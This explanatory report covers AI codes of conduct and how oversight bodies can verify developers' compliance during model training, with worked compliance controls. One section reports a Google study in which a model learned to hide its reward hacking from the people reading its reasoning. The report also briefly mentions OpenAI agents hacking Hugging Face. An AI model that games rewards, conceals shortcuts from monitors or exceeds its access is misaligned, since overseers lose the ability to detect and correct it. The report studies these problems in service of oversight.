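# Assigning an oversight body responsibility for compliance with an AI code of conduct during model development

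## Codes of conduct, oversight bodies and what compliance means

A code of conduct for AI development is a written set of commitments about how a company builds, tests, secures and releases its models, meaning large neural networks like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies typically commit to testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the finished network) from theft, and holding back a release if the tests go badly. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier developers, have adopted many such codes since 2023. They wrote some themselves and signed others that governments had drafted. One code, the European Union's, is backed by a statute.

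An oversight body is responsible for checking that the developer follows its code of conduct. It can be a committee of directors, an audit team, an outside firm or a regulator. Several of the codes initially had no oversight body.

### Codes that companies write for themselves

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which risks it tests for, how much risk it accepts and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Most frameworks deal with catastrophes such as chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over an AI system. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

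Unless a company arranges outside review, only its own staff check whether it complies with its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues report that Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi firm G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, and that OpenAI had promised outside audits of its security controls. The company also mostly decides what happens after a breach, and it can rewrite the framework. Since January 2026, however, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that do not.

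### Voluntary codes from governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Some of these called for third-party oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* pointed out that they lacked details of who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Most of the codes issued in 2024 had the same gap.

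In October 2023 the G7, a group of large democracies, agreed the International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, known as the Hiroshima code. At first, nobody was responsible for checking compliance. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD produced a questionnaire, tested it with 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched it on 7 February 2025. Nineteen organisations filed reports in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's policy observatory, put the total at 24 by late 2025.

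The OECD still runs the scheme. In mid-2026 it launched version 2.0, which it presented as a streamlined form that smaller firms could manage (OECD, 2026). Organisations can file at any time, and the OECD invites them to update their answers every year. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 go into its next analytical review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name, so readers can at least compare one company's account with another's, or with its own from a year earlier. But the companies describe their own practices, so a report is evidence of what a company told the OECD about itself. The OECD has also stressed that a place on its list is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The scheme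 has no penalty for a company that breaks the code.

Canada's September 2023 voluntary code for advanced generative AI is even weaker on this point. Developers of systems for public use commit to having third parties audit those systems before release, but no body is responsible for checking whether the audits took place. The government intended the code as a temporary measure until Parliament passed an AI statute, but the bill lapsed in January 2025.

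Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the news site Nordot reported. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, which is why many of the company documents described above exist. Under the sixth commitment, as reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, signatories will keep "internal accountability and governance frameworks" under review and assign roles, responsibilities and resources. Each company therefore chooses who checks its compliance, and there is no common body to receive complaints and no sanction.

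The most recent American code is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point document that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. In December the companies accepted dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold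 a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

AI companies still sign voluntary codes that have no body to check compliance. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power.

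### The EU Code and its legal standing

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) dates from 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it to accompany the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third and last chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

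The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool. The Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance with the EU AI Act. A signatory that adheres to it gets a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

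Under the Code's statement of objectives, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A developer could carry out every measure in the Code and still lose a case about its legal duties. Departing from the Code is not in itself an offence, and a developer that did so could argue that it met the Act's requirements by other means. Fines apply to breaches of the Act and can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts these fines with the White House pledge.

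The Commission's AI Office, a public authority, checks compliance here, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. The same issue describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, including CeSIA, argue that the most demanding duties still rest on the providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. That seems a fair criticism of a scheme only months into enforcement, and it applies more strongly to every voluntary code above.

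Kroet (2025) reported in August that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it signed the White House commitment fourteen months later. Neither Nvidia nor any Chinese developer is on the European list, though this does not show that they formally declined.

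### The stages of development, and what outsiders can see of them

Developers build a large model in stages. They first collect and filter data such as text, code and images, sometimes removing dangerous material such as virology protocols. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next fragment of that data, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests, use tools and work through long problems, which can change its abilities a good deal. Employees then usually use the model inside the company for programming and research before the public has it. Finally, the developer releases the model as an app, as a paid service for other software, or as weights that anyone can download. These stages can repeat or overlap, since developers often return a released model to post-training and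 staff may use early versions while training continues.

Commitments in a code apply at every stage of development, but outsiders can observe mainly the last. If a developer promises to test for cyberattack skills at a certain point in pretraining but skips the test because it needs the chips for another job, the finished model will look the same as if the test had been run. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a data filter was switched on, because the training data is secret. If the developer let test questions into the post-training data, the model's scores will be inflated, and so will its scores on any later outside test that uses the same questions. Weak security around the weights may leave no public sign, even after a theft.

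Some breaches can be detected after release. Anyone can notice a missing safety report, and independent researchers can test whether they can persuade a model to give help it should refuse. But a check at release comes too late to prevent harms that start earlier, such as theft of the weights during training or damage by a model that staff are already running as an autonomous agent.

The public often learns about the earlier stages by accident. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without the proper security checks. The newspaper learned this from company emails it had seen, and no oversight body had published the finding.

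People inside the company can find it nearly as hard as outsiders to judge compliance. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the staff who carry out a safety framework and almost everyone else, including senior managers, directors and employees on other projects. A board that hears about testing only from the head of the team that did it has little independent basis for believing the account.

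### Compliance and adequacy

A developer can pass a compliance review, which checks whether it does what its code says, and fail an adequacy review, which checks whether following the code would keep risk at an acceptable level, or the reverse.

A company can comply fully with a code that does not control the risk. In an invented example, a company's framework commits it to test each new model for biological-weapons risk before release, using a multiple-choice virology examination, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80%. The model scores 71%. A compliance reviewer finds nothing wrong, because the company ran the test on time, kept the records and had the right executive sign the decision. An adequacy reviewer finds that the examination measures recall of textbook facts and does not test whether the model can help a novice fix a failed laboratory procedure, which is arguably where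 the danger lies. The company also tested the model without the web search that customers will have.

Some real provisions raise the same difficulty. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have already deployed. Under such a clause, a developer might lower its precautions after a rival's release and remain compliant, and only an adequacy review would assess whether it should have done so. The White House commitment has a similar weakness. Board committees are to review compliance, but the companies themselves are to set the minimum internal standards for their controls, so a company with undemanding standards could get a clean result without any dishonesty.

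Compliance is still worth checking separately because it is a narrower question and usually easier to settle with records, whereas experts disagree about how much risk a given model poses. A strong code also offers no protection if nobody follows it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories of the EU Code's safety chapter must assess both their framework's adequacy and their own adherence to it at least once a year after a model reaches the market, and sooner if there is reason to think either has declined.

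Homewood and colleagues use "review" for checks against voluntary standards and "audit" for checks against legal duties, which tend to be more formal and to give a higher level of assurance. The White House's "external auditor" will be checking voluntary promises, so the word "auditor" alone does not indicate how thorough the work will be.

### Four kinds of oversight body

| Oversight body | Who does the checking | To whom it answers | Main weakness |
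|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Directors, ideally without management jobs | The full board | Depends on what managers tell it |
| Internal audit | Employees from outside the teams they check | The board | The company controls their pay and careers |
| Outside reviewer | An accounting, testing, security or law firm | Its client, under a contract | The developer usually pays, and limits access |
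| Public authority | Officials, such as those of the AI Office | Government and the courts | Works largely from the developer's own documents |

A developer can have all four kinds of oversight body, and each can make up for some of what another lacks. An internal audit team can see training logs that a regulator would have to request, but it cannot impose a fine as a regulator can. The EU Code combines an authority outside the company with a division of duties inside it. Providers must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these responsibilities. The White House commitment has the companies set up a board committee, an internal team and an outside auditor, but it involves no public authority.

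## Turning the code into checks along the development timeline

A reviewer can check a commitment only if someone has defined what would count as breaking it, and for many commitments in AI codes no one has. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before it makes final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would comply with that sentence even if it consulted no experts. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its security measures to "evolve substantially", which almost no conduct could contradict. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI called its own risk thresholds "speculative", so a reviewer checking whether a model had crossed one would first have had to ask OpenAI where the threshold currently lay.

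Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional wording with if-then commitments, which name a condition and what the company must do when it is met. For instance, a clause might require outside consultation whenever a model scores within ten points of a threshold. Without such wording, the reviewer must either spend time defining the terms or report that compliance cannot be determined. At worst, the review becomes a box-ticking exercise that the company passes because almost anything it did would satisfy the commitment.

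Some commitments specify an action but no deadline. Google had promised, under the G7's Hiroshima code and again at Seoul, to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked a model card, the document in which developers usually publish this information, in apparent violation of those promises. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the model had undergone pre-release testing, which did not fulfil the promise to publish. But the G7 wording that Fortune quotes sets no deadline, so Google could have argued that its report was not late.

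### Three ways to assess compliance

Homewood and colleagues compare three ways of measuring a company against its framework. The one that takes the least work is to grade the company's compliance with each sentence as written, either as pass or fail or on a scale such as "compliant", "partially compliant" and "noncompliant". Outsiders can easily follow the result because they can read each graded sentence in the published framework. But two competent reviewers may grade the same vague sentence differently, and the company learns little about what to fix.

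The company can instead translate its framework into controls. It lists the outcomes each commitment requires, then attaches specific actions to each outcome. In Homewood and colleagues' mock example, the outcome is that a model's safety case (the written argument that it is safe enough to deploy) stays accurate after deployment. The controls include having two named staff members monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats it assumes every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. Finance and technology companies already work this way, so the company can borrow their standards and use auditors who know the method. However, controls are expensive to set up, and rigid ones can slow a company's response to a new risk. A company can also carry out a control without achieving its purpose, for example if nobody at the post-release meeting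 has read the safety case.

A process maturity framework scores how well a company runs each process, usually on a five-level scale. Homewood and colleagues apply one to a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. A company at level 1 does little or no forecasting. At level 3, it consistently follows a fully described process and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At level 5, its forecasters perform as well as the best in the world, and a reviewer can recalculate their accuracy scores. The company complies once it reaches a target, often level 3. The method suits work too complex or unsettled to reduce to yes-or-no questions, and staff can see from it what to improve next. But the company has to define several levels when compliance needs only one, and Homewood and colleagues think the method probably goes beyond what a compliance review requires.

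Controls seem the best of the three for checks during development. A reviewer usually needs to know whether a particular test took place before a particular point in training, and a maturity score could easily hide this. A company with an excellent testing process might still have bypassed it once, in the training run that mattered. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could begin with a light set of controls covering its key commitments and expand it later. They also warn that controls need detailed evidence, because a reviewer cannot test them from organisation charts and board minutes alone.

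### What scores based on public documents can show

The fullest test of grading companies against a code's own wording used the 2023 White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They found that the eight commitments gave no usable criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they looked for documents showing that the company had done what it promised. They counted only information that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

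The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero here means that the search found no adequate public evidence, not that Meta left its weights unprotected. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have security reasons for not describing its defences. They also think the weight-security commitment was a poor fit for signatories that largely do not develop models. High scores need caution too, because the indicators keep the original wording and some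 are still vague, such as whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. The scores also do not distinguish what companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies report on their progress, for example six months after signing. The December 2025 transparency index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores disclosure, not adherence. The center's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a point for disclosing the name of its web crawler and how site owners can opt out. Google would get the same point if the crawler ignored the opt-outs. Such scores can put pressure on secretive companies, but an oversight body that wants to know what happened during training needs the developer's internal records.

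### A worked control

Measure 1.2 in the safety chapter of the EU Code (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) would take a lot of work to turn into checks. Signatories must run "lighter-touch" evaluations at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life. These tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a change in who has access, or a new tool or permission for the model. The developer chooses its own trigger points and must describe and justify them in its framework. A reviewer would struggle to fail anyone under the measure as it stands, because the developer has so much room to argue about what is appropriate.

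*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes the duty more definite. Under the template, a developer tests the model each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is usually the raw number of operations adjusted for improvements in training methods. The developer also tests after each phase of post-training, before new teams get access, before the model gets new tools and before the company uses it for significant internal operations. The template leaves a blank for the developer to justify its choices.

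Suppose that a developer trains a model for 100 days at a steady 2 × 10^24 operations a day, reaching 2 × 10^26 in total. It commits to a check at 10^25 operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and at every doubling after that. It counts raw operations because a reviewer can read these from the computing cluster's logs, whereas effective compute is an estimate that the developer could dispute. The control might look like this:

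| Part of the control | Content |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of the evaluation team, with a named deputy |
| Trigger | Cumulative training compute reaches 10^25 operations, and each doubling thereafter |
| Action | Save a copy of the model and run a fixed set of automated tests for cyberattack and biological-weapons skills |
| Record | An entry in a register: trigger, copy tested, date, scores, decision, signature and framework version |
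| Evidence | The cluster's compute log, the job scheduler's log, the saved copy and the raw test outputs |
| Pass condition | The tests finish within two days of the trigger. If any score exceeds its alert level, the owner opens a fuller evaluation within two more days |

The reviewer can work out how many entries to expect without asking anybody. If total compute is C, the number of checks is 1 + log2(C / 10^25), with the logarithm rounded down to a whole number. Here C / 10^25 is 20 and the base-2 logarithm of 20 is about 4.3, so there should be five. After the run, the reviewer compares the register with the compute log and finds this:

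| Trigger (operations) | Day reached | Tests finished | Scores | Decision | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 5 | Day 6 | Below alert levels | Continue | Pass |
| 2 × 10^25 | 10 | Day 11 | Below alert levels | Continue | Pass |
| 4 × 10^25 | 20 | Day 21 | Cyber above alert level | Fuller cyber evaluation opened on day 22 | Pass |
| 8 × 10^25 | 40 | No entry | None | None | Fail |
| 1.6 × 10^26 | 80 | Day 81 | Cyber and biology above alert levels | Full risk assessment opened on day 82 | Pass |

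The developer passed on day 21 despite the model's worrying score because the owner responded as the control required. The pass condition concerns the developer's conduct. If a high score counted as a compliance failure, the evaluation team would have a reason to choose weak tests.

The register alone contains four satisfactory entries and nothing to suggest a fifth was due. The reviewer can find the gap only by comparing the register with the compute log, which a different team keeps for its own purposes. This comparison also makes a cover-up harder. If the owner noticed the omission on day 75 and added an entry dated day 41, the scheduler would have no matching job, and the raw outputs would be missing or carry the wrong date. To hide the omission, the owner would have to falsify records in several systems, at least one of which another team controls.

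Because of the omission, nobody completed a routine check between day 21 and day 81, while the total compute used to train the model grew almost fourfold. At some point in those sixty days, the model passed the alert level for biology. If the developer kept the day-40 copy, it can test that copy now to learn whether the model had already passed the alert level by then. The result would help the oversight body judge how serious the lapse was, but it would come too late for anyone to slow down or tighten security on day 42. The developer may also have had a good reason for skipping the check, such as a fault in the testing software, so the register should have a place to record exceptions, with the reason for each and the name of whoever approved it at the time.

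An adequacy review should catch the weaknesses in this control. At a steady training speed, the gaps between checks are 5, 10, 20 and then 40 days, so the longest wait comes when the model is most capable. Post-training could also go unchecked, since in this example the developer could add more than 10^26 operations of it before reaching the next doubling. A sensible developer would add a maximum interval between checks, perhaps 20 days, and the stage-based triggers in METR's template. The two-day limit isn't ideal either, because training continues while the tests run. Two days add 40% to the model's compute at the first trigger and 2.5% at the last.

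### A problem that compute triggers would miss

A developer can run every scheduled test and still miss a problem in the training set-up. Google published an example in October 2026. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score in training without properly doing the task. If training also scores the written reasoning, the model may learn to omit its shortcuts from that reasoning. To estimate that effect, Google analysed an existing training run that scored the reasoning.

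The model did learn to mention its hacking less. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

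A reviewer who saw only the finished model would have seen it mention shortcuts less often, and might well have called that progress. To find the error, someone had to examine the training configuration or compare copies of the model from different points in the run. A control for this would be triggered at the start of each run and whenever the scoring changes. An engineer who did not write the set-up would confirm which parts of the model's output the scoring has access to, and the dated configuration file would be the record. As a second check, the evaluation team could measure the share of shortcuts the model doesn't mention at each compute trigger.

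The EU Code partly addresses this problem by expecting developers to report to the AI Office on whether their safeguards still work, for example if a model's reasoning has become harder for people to read. But these reports are for models that are going on the market, so they may not cover an experimental run like Google's.

### The EU Code's timetable

Most of the EU Code's fixed dates fall around release. Its two main documents are the framework and the Model Report, which explains why a particular model's risks are acceptable.

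| Duty | When |
|---|---|
| Confirm the framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Run lighter evaluations | At the developer's own trigger points, throughout the model's life |
| Carry out a full risk assessment | Before release, and again when circumstances require a new Model Report |
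| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Update the Model Report | When its justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for the developer's most capable models |
| Assess the framework's adequacy and the company's adherence | Every 12 months from release, or sooner if there is reason to think either has materially weakened |
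| Keep the technical documentation | For at least 10 years after release |

Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines. A document is "confirmed" once it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so meeting the first deadline depends on whether the right people have signed. That deadline can come late for a developer with no earlier framework. If the developer in the example had none and notified the Commission on the day training began, it would have until day 28 to confirm one. By then the model would have passed its first three trigger points, and a reviewer would have had no confirmed framework to check them against.

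The annual assessment covers both adequacy and compliance. For adequacy, the developer considers whether its processes suit its models now and over the following 12 months. For compliance, it must list every instance of non-adherence since the last assessment, with the reasons, and draw up a remediation plan if it might happen again. This duty is useful, but the deadline is counted from the model's release. If the developer in the example released its model on day 160, the assessment would be due by day 525, about sixteen months after the skipped check. The developer would have to act sooner if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the lapse had materially undermined its adherence, but that depends on someone noticing the lapse.

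The rules for Model Reports are closer to ready-made controls. Each report must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding, and the developer must update the report if one of them occurs. An oversight body can copy those conditions into its own list of triggers. The developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will be out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other updates it has "a reasonable amount of time", which a control should replace with a number of days.

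Developers must also be able to show the AI Office their main processes and decisions on request, but they may gather this material from different places once the request arrives. This is risky for checks during training. According to the Code's recitals on serious incidents, scattered information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time it is needed. A register that staff fill in at each trigger takes little effort by comparison, and it makes it much harder for the developer to reconstruct a favourable account afterwards.

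### When to hold reviews

Controls produce evidence continuously, but someone has to decide when an independent reviewer will look at it. Homewood and colleagues consider reviews held ad hoc, at regular intervals or after particular events.

An ad hoc review happens when the company chooses, which suits a company trying out the idea, and the minimalist option includes it. But the company can wait until its records look good, and outsiders have no assurance that another review will follow. Regular reviews, usually annual, remove that discretion. Staff may still improve their conduct as the date approaches and relax afterwards. A year is also a long time in AI development, and the invented run above would fit easily between two annual reviews.

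An event-based review is triggered by a type of event defined in advance, such as a planned release or a major incident. If staff behave better because they expect the review, they at least do so at a time of high risk. But a review tied to a release may delay the release, which companies will resist, and problems can build up unseen if no event occurs for a long time.

Homewood and colleagues recommend annual reviews for both their more ambitious and their comprehensive options, because more frequent ones may not justify the cost. An annual schedule is reasonable for a thorough outside review of the whole framework, but too slow for checks during training. These checks need not be expensive, since an internal auditor might need only an afternoon to compare a register of five entries with a compute log. A developer could do this at the end of pretraining and again before release, and use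 the annual review to examine whether the controls are adequate.

### Who may amend the code

A company can also avoid a breach by changing the commitment, and frameworks change often. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework. It removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities tracked under the framework and added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model to exclude theft by certain sophisticated insiders. A compliance reviewer would have reached a different view of Anthropic's insider protections depending on whether they used the standard from before or after the change.

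Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to hold back more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. In the new version, Anthropic no longer promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that the world could be less safe if one company paused while others pressed on. Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it sets for itself. A reviewer can check progress only towards the goals Anthropic has chosen to list, and Cheng pointed out in 2026 that these did not include one for alignment, the work of making a model's aims match what its developers intend.

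None of this shows that the companies broke their own rules. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can elect directors. Revisions can also be improvements, since a framework written in 2023 would be a poor guide to the models of 2026. But the people who propose a revision may also be under pressure to release a model.

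The EU Code handles framework changes mainly through disclosure. A framework must describe how the company will update it and determine that an update is confirmed. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why, and the company must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The Code does not require the AI Office's approval, and it does not forbid changes in the middle of a training run. Under California's law, a large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Both rules give reviewers a record of changes, but neither would stop a company from changing its framework a week before release.

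An oversight body could go further and hold each training run to the version in force when the run began, requiring the body's consent before any weaker requirement takes effect for that run. Stricter requirements could apply at once. The developer would need an exception for faulty tests, so that it doesn't have to repeat a broken test for 100 days because the framework names it. In that case, the owner would record the old test, the new one and the reason for the change in the register before the next trigger point.

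## Dividing responsibility within the developer

In the invented training run above, the head of the evaluation team was responsible for the check that the company missed on day 40, and another team kept the log that showed the gap. Someone else has to compare the two records, report the gap and, if necessary, stop the run. Commitment 8 of the EU Code covers how a signatory divides such responsibilities. The signatory must describe the division in its safety framework, which the AI Office receives, and a reviewer can compare the description with how the company actually works.

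### The four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk. Ownership means managing the risks, including running those processes and responding to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and watching how they do the job. Assurance means giving the people in charge of oversight a reasoned judgement on whether the processes are adequate.

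The company allocates these responsibilities across five levels. The top level is the management body in its supervisory function (in most companies, the non-executive directors) or another independent body, such as a council. The second is the senior executives, and the third is the operational teams that build and test models. The last two, which the Code includes only "if available", are internal assurance providers, such as an audit team, and external ones, such as an auditing firm.

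Developers can divide the responsibilities in whatever way suits their structure. But the Code also describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the presumption | Lighter rule for small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or one or more independent bodies | One member of the supervisory board can take primary responsibility |
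| Ownership | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, with managers below them responsible for particular projects | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | At least one executive has this task |
| Assurance | Someone such as a chief audit executive, with an internal audit team or equivalent, and outside assurance as appropriate | The supervisory board periodically assesses the processes, for example by approving the framework assessment |

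A developer must meet all four conditions to benefit from the presumption. A developer without an audit team or equivalent hasn't necessarily broken the Code, but it must show that its own arrangement is clear and suits its risks.

The assurance duty covers whether the company's processes are adequate. The separate framework assessment covers whether staff follow the framework, and the Code does not assign that assessment to anyone in particular. A developer that wants its auditors to also review compliance should therefore write that into their mandate.

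### Separating the monitor from the builders

Under the presumption, the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for the business activities that may produce it. A head of research, for example, wants the next model finished on time, so if they also judge whether a test result is worrying, they gain from deciding that it isn't.

The wording bars one person from holding both jobs but does not specify to whom the monitor reports. A chief risk officer who reported to the head of research would seem to satisfy the text but defeat its purpose. Another difficulty is that in most companies the head of research and the chief risk officer both report to the chief executive.

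It is also unclear who should run the tests. The Code's definition of ownership covers managing the risk assessment process, while the presumption gives the monitoring executive the job of "conducting risk assessments". The head of research and the chief risk officer could each claim the work or assume the other was doing it, so a framework should assign the work to one of them.

The Code requires small firms to give an executive the monitoring task, but does not repeat the ban on that executive running research or product development. This most naturally means that one person may do both. One recital supports this reading because it calls for simplified compliance where proportionate, but under another, signatories should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A small firm that can separate the jobs would be wise to do so.

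The European Commission's study of Commitment 8, published on 28 October 2026, addresses how providers should interpret the commitment and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. Its legal analysis considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each rule. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect). For small firms, ordinary meaning and proportionality could support letting one person do both jobs, while purpose and *effet utile* could support separating them.

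The study also compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses this comparison and the legal analysis to derive implementation priorities for all three measures, and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 only. A company that completes the checklist could therefore still have to work out whether its monitors have enough staff or whether employees feel able to object.

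### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the management body to oversee the resources given to everyone with a risk responsibility, including staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power is easy to forget in a budget, although evaluators need many of the same chips as the engineers who train the model. In the hypothetical training run, reserving an extra 2% of the training compute for tests would take 4 × 10^24 operations, or two days of the cluster's time. The head of research would notice the loss, so it is better to agree the reserve before training starts. The Code sets no minimum and requires only that resources be appropriate to the risk.

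Under Measure 8.3, developers should promote a healthy risk culture, meaning that people with risk responsibilities take "a reasoned and balanced approach". The Code gives examples of indicators, several of which a reviewer can check from records: whether the company told workers about its whistleblower policy every year, whether it acted on internal reports, and whether staff in anonymous surveys knew where to raise concerns and felt comfortable doing so. The surveys help a reviewer interpret the other records, since an unused reporting channel may mean that nothing is wrong or that people are afraid to use it. Other indicators cover incentives for staff who assess risk, and whether the company avoids retaliating against people who give the authorities information that they reasonably believe to be true.

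### The three lines model

Commitment 8 closely resembles the three lines model, which banks and many other companies use to divide up risk management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains the model and applies it to AI companies. The first line is the people who provide the product and manage its risks, such as the staff who approve loans at a bank. The second line gives them expert help, but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board.

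The first line corresponds to ownership in the Code, the second to support and monitoring, and the third to assurance. The board provides oversight, and outside auditors provide further assurance. At a research laboratory, Schuett would give the lowest level of first-line responsibility to the researchers who lead individual projects and the highest to executives such as the chief scientist.

The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators began to recommend it. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%. Both surveys were of auditors, so they probably overstate how common the model is among companies in general.

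There is much less evidence that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, only studies of internal audit on its own. One was a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and the study measured perceived risk rather than actual risk. The model also failed to prevent some past scandals, though the companies involved may have implemented it badly.

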